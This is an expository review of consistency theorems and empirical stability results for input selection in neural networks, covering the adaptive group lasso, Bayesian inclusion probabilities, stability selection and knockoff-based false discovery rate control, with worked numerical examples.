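In *Consistent Feature Selection for Analytic Deep Neural Networks*, Dinh and Ho prove that the adaptive group lasso can select the right inputs in networks with any number of layers. The method fits a network with the ordinary group lasso, then refits it with heavier penalties on the inputs whose weights were small in the first fit.

Dinh and Ho start from the set of all weight settings that compute the true function. This set can be very complicated and need not consist of separate points. The usual proofs in statistics study the error near a single best setting, and they fail if the weights can move away from that setting without raising the error. Dinh and Ho illustrate this with the function (x − y)², which is zero along the whole line x = y. When the function's value is small, (x, y) must be close to the line, but it can be far from any particular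 point on it.

A result called Łojasiewicz's inequality extends this idea to networks:

expected error − lowest possible error ≥ c · (distance to the set)^ν

Here c and ν are positive constants. A network whose expected error is close to the minimum therefore has weights close to some setting in the set. With enough data, the training error is close to the expected error for all weight settings at once, so the group lasso fit approaches the set.

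The penalty then determines which part of the set the fit approaches. Zeroing the columns of irrelevant inputs lowers the penalty without changing the function, so the fit moves towards settings where those columns are zero, which Dinh and Ho call "well-behaved". The weights of relevant inputs cannot also shrink to zero, because the network cannot compute the true function without them.

After the first pass, the irrelevant inputs have small weights that may not be exactly zero, and the adaptive pass removes them. Suppose the overall penalty strength ζ is 0.01 and the exponent γ is 2. The penalty per unit of norm is then 0.01/0.01² = 100 for an irrelevant input with a first-pass norm of 0.01, but only 0.01 for an input with a first-pass norm of 1. If deleting the irrelevant input raises the training error by at most 50 per unit of norm removed, deletion always lowers the penalty by more than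 it raises the error, so the best solution sets that input's weights to exactly zero. As the amount of data grows, the first-pass norms of irrelevant inputs keep falling, so their penalty per unit of norm eventually exceeds any fixed bound on the increase in error.

Dinh and Ho's earlier proof, for networks with one hidden layer of tanh units, required the fitted network to have exactly as many hidden units as the true function needs. With five units, there are then 3,840 parameter settings that compute the same function, from 5! reorderings of the units combined with 2⁵ sign changes. The deep-network theorem removes this restriction, so it also covers a network of ten units fitted to data from a network of five.

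*Searching for Minimal Optimal Neural Networks* (Ho and Dinh, 2021) uses a similar penalty to find the right number of hidden units. An oversized network can contain duplicate units that together compute what one unit could. For example, a unit with an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 2 has a weight norm of √5, or about 2.24. Two units with incoming and outgoing weights of 1 together compute the same function, but their norms add up to 2√2, or about 2.83, so merging them lowers the penalty. Ho and Dinh prove that the adaptive version of the penalty recovers the correct number of units in one-hidden-layer tanh networks with probability approaching one.

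### What each assumption does

The weights must be bounded, meaning that each lies between −A and A for some fixed A. This prevents a network from making the weights of a relevant input arbitrarily small and compensating in later layers. As a result, the norm of each relevant input's weights is at least some positive minimum in every weight setting that computes the true function.

The proof requires analytic activation functions, which equal their Taylor series near every point. Tanh and sigmoid are analytic, but ReLU is not because it has a kink at zero. The proof uses this property to apply Łojasiewicz's inequality and to conclude that two networks with the same outputs on the observed range of inputs are the same function everywhere. Dinh and Ho expect that other tools could handle activations with kinks, but say the extension would take considerable work.

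The theorem assumes that the network and its inputs stay the same while the number of examples grows. The examples therefore eventually outnumber the weights, so the network is over-parameterised only at first, although its weights never become unique. Dinh and Ho say that problems such as the search for cancer genes need a different theory, because the inputs greatly outnumber the patients.

The inputs must have a **positive density**, meaning that they can take every combination of values within some region, so none can be an exact copy of another. The theorem doesn't need the stricter limits on correlation that the ordinary lasso needs for linear regression. The inputs in the ISLaB simulations meet the condition even with a correlation of 0.99. Read strictly, the condition excludes inputs that take only a few values, such as genetic markers.

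Dinh and Ho also assume that the true function is one the network can compute exactly, and that the noise is well behaved.

### How often the method succeeds

Dinh and Ho tested the method on simulated data that largely fit these assumptions. The true function was a network with 50 inputs, ten of them relevant, and three hidden layers of 20 units each. They generated 100 datasets of 5,000 examples each. The adaptive method selected exactly the right inputs in 63 datasets, and the plain group lasso did so in none.

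Except in one run where both methods produced a constant function, the group lasso always kept the ten relevant inputs but failed to remove the others. The adaptive method was good at removing irrelevant inputs but sometimes removed relevant ones too.

A failure rate of 37% is high for such favourable conditions. The network had about 1,900 weights, and there were more than twice as many examples. The result does not contradict the theorem, which guarantees success only with enough data and does not specify how much is enough.

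Dinh and Ho also used the Boston house prices from the LassoNet experiment. The group lasso kept all 13 original inputs, and the adaptive method kept 11. When they added 13 columns of random noise, the group lasso was poor at separating the noise from the original inputs.

### When inclusion probabilities are right

*Consistent Sparse Deep Learning* (Sun, Song and Liang, 2021) proves a similar result for Bayesian networks. Its prior resembles the spike-and-slab prior, with a very narrow Gaussian in place of the spike at zero. The result holds even if the number of inputs grows exponentially with the number of examples, provided that a sufficiently sparse network can approximate the true function.

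To keep the order of the hidden units from affecting inclusion probabilities, they convert every network to a standard form before counting how often a connection appears, so that equivalent networks count as the same one. They also define each input's inclusion probability as the total posterior probability of the networks in which that input has a path to the output. An input can therefore have a high probability even if different networks connect it in different ways.

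Sun and colleagues define the true network as the one with the fewest connections among those that approximate the true function to within a tolerance that shrinks as the data grow. Under the conditions of their theorem, the posterior inclusion probability of each connection approaches one if the connection is in this network and zero if it is not. The median probability model then recovers the network's connections, and therefore its inputs, with probability approaching one.

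This network may not use the same inputs as the true function. Suppose the true function is x₁ + 0.01x₂, with both inputs uniform between −1 and 1. Leaving out x₂ causes a typical error of about 0.006. If the tolerance is 0.01, the sparsest acceptable network uses x₁ alone, so a method that selects only x₁ counts as correct even though x₂ is relevant. If the function stays fixed, the network would include x₂ once the tolerance became small enough. But if the function changes as more inputs become available, some relevant inputs could always have effects below the tolerance. Sun and colleagues state that identifying the true function's inputs requires extra assumptions, and they leave open which ones.

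The theorem also depends on an identifiability condition. Among the networks that predict almost as well as the true one, the posterior must give almost no probability to those with different connections, once all are in standard form. Sun and colleagues prove that the posterior concentrates on networks with nearly correct predictions, and they need this condition to conclude that it also concentrates on networks with the correct connections. The condition is hard to verify for a real dataset, because that requires knowing which sparse networks predict equally well.

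Their simulations show that the method can select the inputs that the true function depends on. In one simulation, only five of 2,000 inputs affected the outcome, and the inputs were correlated with each other at about 0.5. The fitted network was slightly over-parameterised, with 12,053 weights and constants for 10,000 training examples. The table gives the average number of inputs that each method selected over ten datasets. All three methods kept the five relevant inputs every time.

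| Method | Inputs selected with tanh units | Inputs selected with ReLU units |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 5 | 5 |
| Sparse-input penalty | 36.1 | 136.3 |
| Dynamic pruning | 55.6 | 67.8 |

In another simulation, a small neural network generated the data. The method again found exactly the right inputs in all ten datasets, but 38% of the connections it selected were not in the generating network. A second round of selection reduced this to 15%. The method can find the right inputs even when some of its connections are wrong, which is encouraging for feature selection, but individual connections should be interpreted with caution.

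### Assuming away equally good solutions

*Sparse Bayesian Deep Functional Learning with Structured Region Selection* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains more directly what such an identifiability condition excludes. It studies functional data, in which each input is a whole curve, such as the electrical signal of a heartbeat. Its method summarises overlapping segments of the curve as separate numbers, which it feeds to a network. All the first-layer weights of a segment share one switch, so the method selects segments directly.

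Zhu and colleagues prove that the inclusion probabilities approach the correct values and that the selected segments cover the correct part of the curve. The proof requires the signal to be strong enough over most of that part, and it assumes that no correlated sparse solutions give nearly equal predictions using different segments. They do not claim that real curves meet this assumption. When neighbouring parts of a curve are highly correlated, they recommend treating the selection as a "predictive sparse representative" rather than the one true answer.

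Their experiment with meat samples, which predicted water content from how much near-infrared light the meat absorbed at each wavelength, illustrates the problem. The selection covered the whole reference band for water, from 965 to 985 nanometres, but only about 20% of the selected range lay inside that band. The method also favoured wavelengths around 930 nanometres, which researchers usually associate with fat. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this may be because fat and water content are closely linked. Fat readings can therefore help to predict water content, so the selection may be useful for prediction without identifying the signal of water itself.

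### Why accurate predictions are not enough

Many theorems about sparse networks show only that the fitted function approaches the true one. This is a weaker result than selection consistency. Suppose the true function is x₁ and a method trained on n examples returns

x₁ + x₂/n

With a thousand examples, the second term changes the output by at most 0.001 if x₂ lies between −1 and 1. The prediction error approaches zero as the number of examples, n, grows, but the method still selects the irrelevant input x₂ every time.

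Accurate predictions give some protection against leaving out relevant inputs. If the true function stays fixed and the inputs have a positive density, omitting a relevant input causes an error that more data cannot remove. A method whose predictions converge to the true function must therefore eventually use every relevant input, but it can also keep any number of irrelevant ones. The plain group lasso behaved this way in Dinh and Ho's simulations. They point out that in linear regression, too, the ordinary lasso can estimate the coefficients correctly in the limit and still select the wrong inputs.

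In *Posterior Contraction for Sparse Neural Networks in Besov Spaces with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Lee, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove that the posterior of a sparse Bayesian network approaches the true function at nearly the best possible rate, even if the researcher does not know how smooth the function is. The result covers some functions with jumps, and the network can grow with the data. But the result concerns predictions and does not establish which inputs the fitted networks use.

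Bai, Song and Cheng (2019), in *Adaptive Variational Bayesian Inference for Sparse Deep Neural Network*, prove convergence for a variational approximation to the posterior. They divide the prediction error into three parts, which come from having limited data, from approximating the posterior, and from using a sparse network that cannot match the true function exactly. A larger network reduces the third part and increases the other two. This result also concerns only predictions, so it cannot justify reading the approximate inclusion probabilities as probabilities that the inputs are relevant.

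### Networks that grow with the data

Gene studies often have far more inputs than examples, so the most useful theorems for them allow both the number of inputs and the size of the network to grow. *Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks* (Tan, Liu and Lin, 2026) proves such a theorem for a method called DeepIn. DeepIn places a square matrix B between the inputs and the network, so the network receives weighted combinations of the inputs. A group lasso penalty on the rows of B removes whole combinations, and another on the columns removes inputs.

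The theorem allows the logarithm of the number of inputs to grow almost as fast as a power of the number of examples, but it requires every relevant input, combination and network weight to exceed a minimum strength. It also requires any irrelevant weights that remain to be above a certain size, which nobody can check without knowing which inputs are irrelevant. Tan and colleagues define selection consistency as finding the right number of inputs, combinations and network weights. By itself, this is weaker than finding the right list, because two lists of the same length can contain different inputs.

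The table compares the theorems.

| Theorem | What can grow with the data | What approaches the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dinh and Ho | Nothing, as the network is fixed | The selected inputs |
| Sun and colleagues | Inputs, layers and units | The connections and inputs of the sparsest approximating network |
| Zhu and colleagues | Segments and layers | The selected parts of a curve |
| Tan and colleagues | Inputs and network size | The numbers of inputs, combinations and weights |
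| Lee and colleagues | Layers and units, with a fixed number of inputs | The fitted function |
| Bai and colleagues | Network size | The predictions of the approximate posterior |

### From the theorems to trained networks

For anyone with a particular dataset, the first gap is sample size. The adaptive group lasso theorem guarantees success beyond some number of examples but does not give that number. Its proof limits the first-pass weights of irrelevant inputs to a constant times

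(log n / n)^(1/(4(ν − 1)))

The proof shows that a suitable ν exists but does not give its value. If ν = 2, as in the simplest cases, making this limit ten times smaller takes about 10,000 times as much data, ignoring the logarithm. If ν = 4, it takes about a trillion times as much. The weights may shrink much faster in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee this. The correct penalty strength for the adaptive pass also depends on ν, so researchers choose it by prediction error instead, a method the theorem does not cover.

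Training may also stop at a local optimum, a setting that no small change improves but that is not the best overall. Dinh and Ho, like Tan and colleagues, prove their results for the exact minimum of the penalised error, which no standard training method is certain to find. Sun and colleagues partly address this problem by showing that a local optimum can give correct inclusion probabilities if almost all the posterior probability lies close to it. Reordering the hidden units creates other, equally good optima, so this condition can hold only if all these copies count as one. To find a suitable optimum, Sun and colleagues train the network ten times from different starting points and keep the result with the highest Bayesian evidence. In the simulation with 2,000 inputs, higher evidence went with lower prediction error across 100 training runs. This supports the procedure but doesn't guarantee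 that any of the ten runs reaches a suitable optimum.

*A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks* avoids local optima by selecting the inputs before training any network. If the inputs are independent standard Gaussians, the method averages two kinds of product over the data:

y(xⱼ² − 1) for each input, and y xⱼxₖ for each pair of inputs

The method arranges these averages in a matrix and uses the matrix's leading eigenvectors to find the relevant inputs. For y = x₁², the average for x₁ approaches 2 and all the others approach zero. For y = x₁x₂, only the average for that pair differs from zero. But for y = x₁, every average approaches zero, so the method cannot detect a purely linear effect, a case the theorem excludes by assumption. The method also needs to know or estimate the distribution of the inputs, and the basic version needs a number of examples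 proportional to the square of the number of inputs. For 5,000 genes, that is on the order of 25 million examples. A preliminary screening step reduces the requirement to roughly the number of relevant inputs times the logarithm of the total number of inputs.

None of the theorems in the table shows that a neural network's variational inclusion probabilities inherit selection consistency from the exact posterior. Those from ISLaB's mean-field variant, which treats the weights as independent, could therefore select the wrong inputs even if the exact posterior would select the right ones. *Variational empirical Bayes variable selection in high-dimensional logistic regression* (2025) proves that a variational approximation can inherit this consistency in logistic regression, provided that the nonzero coefficients are not too small, but that model has one coefficient per input and no hidden units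 to reorder or rescale.

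## Correlated inputs and selections that change between runs

The selection theorems generally assume that no input is an exact copy of another, because no amount of data could show which copy is the relevant one. Near-copies cause a similar problem in a study of ordinary size. Suppose the outcome is x₁ plus random noise of the same variance, and an irrelevant input x₂ has a correlation of 0.99 with x₁. On its own, x₁ explains 50% of the variation in the outcome and x₂ explains 49%. By chance, x₂ would fit better about a quarter of the time in a study of 100 patients, and about 1% of the time in a study of 1,000.

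The number of equally good selections grows exponentially with the number of signals that have interchangeable inputs. If a prediction needs ten signals and each has its own three interchangeable genes, 3¹⁰ = 59,049 different lists of ten genes predict equally well. Training returns one of these lists, and the random starting point may decide which.

### Three copies of one input

Suppose three inputs are always equal and the outcome depends on their common value. A model needs at least one copy, and a second or third adds nothing. Seven subsets contain at least one copy: three single copies, three pairs and all three together. If all seven fit equally well, the data rule out only the empty subset, and the prior decides between the others. When each copy has an independent prior probability ψ of being in the model, its inclusion probability is

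ψ / (1 − (1 − ψ)³)

| Prior probability ψ | Inclusion probability of each copy | Copies in the median probability model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57% | 3 |
| 10% | 37% | 0 |
| 1% | 34% | 0 |

With ψ at 50%, the seven subsets are equally probable and each copy appears in four of them. As ψ shrinks, the single-copy subsets become more probable and each copy's inclusion probability approaches one third. When this prior is below about 38%, the median probability model drops all three copies, even though at least one is certainly needed. Priors for sparse networks, including those in the ISLaB simulations, are often far below that.

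A mean-field approximation fails differently because it treats the switches as independent, as it does with two interchangeable connections. It can therefore rule out selecting no copies only by making at least one copy certain to be selected. If ψ is 1% and we ignore the weights, the best solution gives one copy an inclusion probability of 100% and leaves the other two at their prior probability of 1%.

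There are three such solutions, one for each copy, and they are equally good. x₁ may therefore get an inclusion probability of 100% with one random seed and 1% with another. Each network predicts well, but its inclusion probabilities greatly understate the uncertainty about which copy to use. Retraining with different seeds can reveal that uncertainty. If the seeds reach the three solutions equally often, the average probability for each copy is (100% + 1% + 1%)/3 = 34%, which is almost exactly right.

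### What is proved about the median probability model

In *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables*, Barbieri, Berger and colleagues (2018) analyse linear regression with identical copies of an input. They prove that the median probability model keeps either all the copies or none. Under a standard prior that treats all models with at least one copy as fitting equally well, keeping them all gives the best predictions of any single model. The median probability model goes wrong only when each copy's inclusion probability is below one half but the probability that at least one copy belongs in the model is above one half. It then drops every copy, which does little harm if the input is merely helpful, but they write that it "does very poorly" if the input is crucial.

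Their analysis suggests basing the decision on the joint probability that at least one copy belongs in the model. In the three-copies example, this is 100% under every prior in the table. Adjusting the prior is less effective. If every input has a prior probability of 50%, the prior probability that at least one of ten copies belongs is 99.9%, so duplication alone almost forces the input into the model. A researcher can correct for this by lowering the prior for each copy until the group has a prior probability of 50%, which for three copies means about 21% each. But when at least one copy is certainly needed, each has an inclusion probability of only 41%, so the median probability model drops them all.

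Imperfect correlations are less damaging. Barbieri and colleagues compared the median probability model with the best single model for prediction, using two inputs with correlations between −0.9 and 0.9. The two models were the same in 92% of the cases designed to resemble data in which both inputs matter, and in about 85% of those in which one input or neither matters. When they differed, the median probability model almost always had too few inputs. These results may not hold for larger problems, since every theorem they proved for two correlated inputs has a counterexample with three.

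Predicting well is also easier than finding the relevant input. *Conjugate priors for Bayesian Variable Selection in exponential family Generalized Linear Models* (2026) describes a simulation with one informative input and one redundant one. As the correlation between them approached 1, their inclusion probabilities became harder to tell apart and the method recovered the true model less often.

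### How to measure stability

Selection stability is the extent to which the selected inputs agree when a researcher repeats the training with new random seeds or resampled data. The most common measure is the Jaccard index:

number of inputs selected in both runs / number of inputs selected in either run

If one run selects genes A, B, C and D and another selects C, D, E and F, the lists share two of six genes, so their Jaccard index is 2/6, or 0.33. The index ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. With more than two runs, researchers average it over all pairs.

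The index depends on how many inputs each run selects. If two runs each select a fraction p of the inputs at random, their expected index is roughly p/(2 − p). This is 0.03 when each run selects 50 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, and 0.33 when each selects half the inputs. An index of 0.33 therefore indicates strong agreement in the first case but is no better than chance in the second.

The index also counts a near-copy as a different input. If x₁ and x₂ are identical, selecting x₁ and x₅ in one run gives the same information as selecting x₂ and x₅ in another, but the index for the two runs is only 0.33. A low value can therefore come from harmless swaps as well as from selecting noise.

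Counting how many runs select each input shows which selections are stable. Another option, which needs no cut-off, is to measure how much each input's importance score varies between runs. In *Ensembling improves stability and power of feature selection for deep learning models*, Gyawali, Liu and colleagues (2022) divide the standard deviation of each score by its mean over five training runs. On two image datasets, the scores varied most for pixels with a weak signal and pixels highly correlated with another pixel.

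### How stable the selections are

In *Sparse bottleneck neural networks for exploratory non-linear visualization of Patch-seq data*, Bernaerts, Berens and Kobak (2020) tested how much the selected genes depend on the random seed. Patch-seq measures both the gene activity and the electrical behaviour of the same neuron. Their main network used the activity of 1,000 genes to predict 16 electrical properties of 1,213 neurons from mouse motor cortex. It had a bottleneck of two units, so they could plot each neuron as a point on a map. They trained the network with a group lasso penalty, kept the 25 genes with the largest first-layer weights and then continued training without the penalty.

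In ten runs on the same neurons, each pair of runs shared an average of 13 of their 25 genes, a Jaccard index of about 13/37, or 0.35. Two genes, *Pvalb* and *Gad1*, appeared in all ten runs, while 19 appeared in only one. The maps all looked similar and suggested the same biological interpretation. A researcher could therefore use any of the runs to group the neurons, but would get a noticeably different list of genes from each.

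A wider bottleneck of 64 units made the selection much more stable. Pairs of runs shared 21 genes on average, and 16 genes appeared in all ten runs, though the paper attributes the figure of 16 to the motor cortex in one place and the visual cortex in another. With a very weak penalty, the weights of all the genes had similar norms, so the choice of 25 genes was arbitrary. Stronger penalties separated the norms and led to similar sets of genes.

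Atashgahi and colleagues examined how stable the connections are in NeuroFS, the method that drops and restores whole inputs during training. They trained five networks on MNIST from different random sets of connections and measured the distance between them, from 0 for identical networks to 1 for completely different ones. The hidden layers stayed far apart, but the input layers became more alike and the accuracies were close. The final input layers were even more similar when all five networks started with the same connections. Atashgahi and colleagues conclude that NeuroFS is robust to changes in its connections.

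But similar input layers can still produce different lists. Zimmer and colleagues compared the final lists of 50 inputs on four datasets, with five runs per method. LassoNet's lists were generally much more stable than those of NeuroFS and EntryPrune, which had similarly low Jaccard indices. They suggest this is because LassoNet always starts from a dense network, whereas the other two start from a random sparse one.

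They also ran EntryPrune 20 times on MNIST with each of three settings for the share of unselected pixels tried at once. At 20%, the average index was 0.13, so two runs shared only about 11 or 12 of their 50 pixels. At 80%, the selections were more stable, with an average index of 0.21, but the accuracy of a classifier trained on the selected pixels fell from 96.8% to 96.1%. The accuracy of EntryPrune's own network fell further, from 95.8% to 91.5%.

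*Adversarial LassoNet* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for ordinary LassoNet on two other datasets: the set of 77 mouse proteins and ColoredMNIST, a version of the MNIST digits in which colour is linked to the label. The table compares the results with those expected from random selection. For the bottleneck networks, the index is based on the average number of shared genes.

| Method | Data | Inputs selected | Jaccard index | Expected by chance |
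|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck network, 2 units | Mouse neurons | 25 of 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| Bottleneck network, 64 units | Mouse neurons | 25 of at least 1,000 | 0.72 | 0.01 |
| EntryPrune, 20% on trial | MNIST | 50 of 784 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| EntryPrune, 80% on trial | MNIST | 50 of 784 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| LassoNet | ColoredMNIST | about 3% | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| LassoNet | Mouse proteins | about 35% | 0.66 | 0.21 |

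Each method's selections agree across runs more than chance would predict, but the values can't be used to rank the methods because the datasets differ in how many substitutes they contain. The neuron runs also differ only in their seed. New neurons would add another source of variation, so the selections from two separate studies would probably agree less.

### Averaging over many models

A single training run may reach only one of many good solutions, so an obvious remedy is to combine several runs. Gyawali and colleagues average the importance scores of many networks, which differ in penalty strength, depth and stage of training. They then select inputs using knockoffs, artificial copies of the inputs that help limit false selections.

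Their simulation had 1,000 examples and 500 correlated inputs, 25 of them relevant. At one signal strength, the network with the lowest cross-validation error found 53% of the relevant inputs on average, although another network in the search found 61%. The network that predicts best is therefore not necessarily the best at selecting inputs. Averaging the scores of the 500 networks with the lowest errors raised the share to 56%. Choosing the 500 networks instead by statistical leverage, which favours those with an unusually strong influence on the pattern of scores, raised it to 60%.

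The number of selected inputs depends on which networks are used. On data from 675 people with and without Alzheimer's disease, with 7,596 protein measurements each, the single best network led to 46 selected inputs. Averaging over every network from every stage of training reduced this to eight, because many of those networks were poor. Averaging over 100 good networks gave 60 or 61, depending on how the networks were chosen. Gyawali and colleagues interpret the longer lists as greater power to find relevant inputs. This is plausible given the limit on false selections, but nobody knows which of these proteins are relevant.

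Averaging importance scores across networks makes them stable, but it also divides importance among copies of the same input. If each network uses one of three copies, each copy gets about a third of the importance it would have alone, and a cut-off may remove all three.

### Stability selection and groups of inputs

Stability selection runs a selection method on many random subsamples of the data and keeps the inputs that the method selects in a large enough share of them. This filters out inputs selected only because of a few unusual examples, but it can discard the strongest signal when inputs are correlated.

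*Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) calls this problem "vote splitting" and proves that it affects the lasso. The lasso tends to add the input that correlates most strongly with the part of the outcome it has not yet explained. Once it has added one of two near-copies, the other has little left to explain and enters much later or not at all. Which copy enters first can differ between subsamples. If each of three near-copies is selected in a third of the subsamples, and a weaker input with no substitutes is selected in 60%, a cut-off of one half keeps only the weaker input.

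One can avoid this by counting votes for the group. In the example, at least one of the three near-copies is selected in every subsample, so the group easily passes the cut-off. The joint inclusion probability in a Bayesian model uses the same idea. One can then conclude only that the prediction needs at least one of these three inputs, which is less specific but more defensible. That is enough for designing a gene panel, since any member of the group will do, but a biologist would need an experiment to separate them.

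Someone has to define the groups, and correlation does not always divide inputs neatly. If A and B have a correlation of 0.8, and so do B and C, the correlation between A and C can be as low as 0.28, so it is unclear whether A and C belong in the same group. Sometimes the substitute for an input is also a combination of several others. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent, x₃ = x₁ + x₂, and the outcome equals x₃. A model can use x₃ alone or x₁ and x₂ together. Putting all three in one group would suggest that any one of them is enough, but neither x₁ nor x₂ is enough alone.

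### Reporting many good subsets

A researcher can describe such cases accurately by reporting several subsets of inputs that predict well. Statisticians use the term Rashomon set for all the models whose error is within a chosen margin of the lowest. An input is necessary for good predictions with that type of model if every model in the set uses it, and replaceable if only some do.

It is rarely possible to find every good subset of inputs for a neural network. Zimmer and colleagues calculate that there are about 10⁴⁷ ways to choose 25 of the 784 MNIST pixels. Repeated training gives a sample of the good subsets, but the sample may favour some of them, and an input that appears in every run can still be replaceable. In the neuron study, Bernaerts and colleagues retrained the two-unit network on only 423 genes involved in ion channels, and the share of variation it explained fell only from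 39% to 35%. *Gad1*, one of the two genes that had appeared in all ten earlier runs, encodes an enzyme and so presumably was not among the 423. A more direct way to check whether an input is replaceable is to remove it, retrain several times and see how much the accuracy falls.

Restricting the candidates to ion channel genes also made the selection more stable. The number of genes selected in all ten runs rose from two to 13, possibly because there were fewer substitutes. Narrowing the candidates in advance can make a list more reproducible, but this reproducibility depends partly on which candidates the researcher chose.

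Choosing the margin also requires judgement. With test sets as small as those in the gene studies, a researcher cannot tell which of two subsets is better when their results differ by a single error. If the margin is wide enough to include all such subsets, they may have no input in common.

### Adversarial LassoNet

Huang and colleagues change the training itself. For each example, Adversarial LassoNet finds the small change r to the inputs that raises the loss fastest, then minimises a mixture of the ordinary and the perturbed loss:

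(1 − α) · loss(x) + α · loss(x + r)

The setting α controls the weight of the perturbed examples, and the rest of the method is the same as LassoNet. Huang and colleagues assume that inputs with a misleading correlation are often more sensitive to small changes, so training on perturbed examples should discourage the network from using them.

Stability improved on both datasets for which they report it. The Jaccard index rose from 0.46 to 0.52 on ColoredMNIST and from 0.66 to 0.71 on the mouse proteins, though they give no margin of error for these values. On the mouse proteins, the new method also selected slightly more inputs, 37.6% instead of 34.8%. This explains only a little of the increase, since the index expected by chance rises from about 0.21 to 0.23.

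Perturbed training may also improve stability by keeping all copies of an input. Suppose a linear model can put a weight of 1 on one of three identical inputs or a weight of one third on each. The L1 penalty is the same, but a perturbation of total length 0.1 can change the output by 0.1 in the first case and by only 0.058 in the second. The perturbed loss therefore favours spreading the weight, and a model that keeps all three copies cannot switch between them from run to run. If this happens in practice, the method gains stability by keeping redundant inputs, which would make it unsuitable for a gene panel.

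The results on lung cancer screening are harder to interpret. The dataset has 87 samples with 1,264 measurements each. Adversarial LassoNet reached a test accuracy of 76.4% with 256 inputs, and LassoNet reached 72.1% with 119. The test set held about 17 samples, so the difference amounts to less than one sample. When both methods selected about 120 inputs, the adversarial version did slightly worse. Huang and colleagues suggest that too much pressure towards stability can remove inputs that are useful but sensitive to small changes.

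### Stable selections can be wrong

Selecting the same inputs in every run doesn't show that those inputs are relevant. A rule that always selects the first 50 inputs in a data file has a Jaccard index of 1. In the simulations by Høyheim and colleagues with a correlation of 0.99, both variants of their network selected the irrelevant input in all ten runs. A method that never removes an input is also perfectly stable, and the plain group lasso came close to removing none in Dinh and Ho's experiments. Gyawali and colleagues acknowledge this problem, saying that interpreting models with "stable but inconsequential features" is not their goal.

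A repeated mistake can come from the data as well as from the method. In ColoredMNIST, colour predicts the label during training but is unreliable in the shifted test data. Retraining with new seeds or resampling the training data cannot expose this misleading pattern, because it is present in every run and every subsample. Adversarial LassoNet raised accuracy on the shifted data from 47.3% to 51.7%, but its accuracy on data like the training set was still 85.5%, so the more stable selection apparently still relied heavily on colour.

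Selections can differ between runs and still be correct. If several hundred pixels are relevant and each run is limited to 50, two runs can select entirely different pixels, all of them relevant.

Instability limits how accurate the lists can be when their length matches the number of relevant inputs. Suppose exactly 25 genes were relevant in the neuron study. Two runs that each found 19 of them would share at least 19 + 19 − 25 = 13. Pairs of runs shared only 13 genes on average, so a run can have found at most 19 of the relevant genes on average. High stability does not show that the lists are accurate, because ten identical lists could all consist of irrelevant genes.

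## Limiting false selections with knockoff inputs

A laboratory that follows up a list of 50 selected genes needs to know roughly how many of them are false leads. The false discovery rate (FDR) measures this:

FDR = average of (irrelevant inputs selected / all inputs selected)

The false discovery rate is the share of selected inputs that are false, averaged over repetitions of the whole study, where a study that selects nothing counts as zero. Barber and Candès (2014), in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs*, introduced a way to keep this rate below a target chosen by the researcher. With a target of 10% and 100 selected inputs, at most about ten should be false, though a single list may have more because the limit applies only to the average. A method can also achieve a low rate by selecting almost nothing, so researchers also report its power, the share of relevant inputs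 it finds.

For this method, an input is irrelevant if it adds no information about the outcome once all the other inputs are known. This definition usually agrees with the one based on the true function, but it counts two inputs that are exact copies of each other as irrelevant, even if the outcome depends on them.

### Comparing each input with a copy

The original method applied to linear regression. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, extended it to any relationship between the inputs and the outcome. Their version has four steps:

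1. Generate an artificial copy, or knockoff, of each input without using the outcome. Exchanging any inputs with their copies must leave the joint distribution of inputs and copies unchanged.
2. Train a model on the originals and the copies together.
3. Calculate an importance score Zⱼ for each original and Z̃ⱼ for its copy, and take the difference Wⱼ = Zⱼ − Z̃ⱼ.
4. Select the inputs for which Wⱼ is at least some threshold t.

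If the inputs are independent, a fresh random draw from an input's distribution is a valid copy. If they are correlated, the copy of gene A must have the same correlation with gene B as gene A does. Otherwise, an irrelevant gene could outscore its copy because it is correlated with a relevant one. With a valid copy, W for an irrelevant input is as likely to be negative as positive, while W for a relevant input tends to be positive.

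The threshold is the smallest t for which

(1 + number of inputs with W ≤ −t) / (number of inputs with W ≥ t) ≤ q

where q is the target rate. Irrelevant inputs fall on either side equally often, so the number of copies that win by at least t gives an estimate of the number of false selections. The table works through an invented example with a target of 10%.

| Threshold t | Originals that win by at least t | Copies that win by at least t | Estimated FDR |
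|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 9 | 0 | 1/9 = 11% |
| 0.6 | 14 | 0 | 1/14 = 7% |
| 0.4 | 23 | 1 | 2/23 = 9% |
| 0.2 | 35 | 4 | 5/35 = 14% |

The lowest acceptable threshold is 0.4, so the method selects 23 inputs. The first row shows a limitation of the method. At least ten inputs must pass before the estimate can fall to 10%, even if no copy wins, and one winning copy raises the minimum to 20. If only six inputs matter, the method will usually select nothing, however strong their effects are. At this target, it could not have selected any inputs in the ISLaB simulations, which had only four.

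*Data-driven sparse identification of governing PDEs via knockoff filters and multi-criteria trade-offs* (2026) gives a short proof that the rule works. Let F₊ be the number of irrelevant inputs with W ≥ t, and F₋ the number with W ≤ −t. The rule ensures that the false share of the selection is at most

q · F₊ / (1 + F₋)

Because the signs are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, F₊/(1 + F₋) averages at most 1, so the FDR is at most q. For example, with two irrelevant inputs and a fixed threshold, the ratio is 2, ½, ½ or 0 with equal probability, and its average is ¾.

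Barber and Candès also describe a version without the 1 in the numerator. They prove a weaker result for it, which limits the average of false selections divided by (all selections + 1/q). Omitting the 1 matters when few inputs are selected. If no input is relevant, the difference with the largest absolute value is positive half the time. Whenever it is positive, this version selects at least that input, so its FDR is at least 50%, whatever the target.

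### DeepPINK

Lu, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *DeepPINK*, first fed the originals and copies into an ordinary network, which often found few of the relevant inputs. They then added a layer that combines each input with its copy before the rest of the network receives either:

output of pair j = zⱼxⱼ + z̃ⱼx̃ⱼ

The two weights start out equal and compete during training. To score the inputs, DeepPINK multiplies the later weight matrices together, which gives one number wⱼ for each pair, and calculates

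Wⱼ = (zⱼwⱼ)² − (z̃ⱼwⱼ)² = wⱼ²(zⱼ² − z̃ⱼ²)

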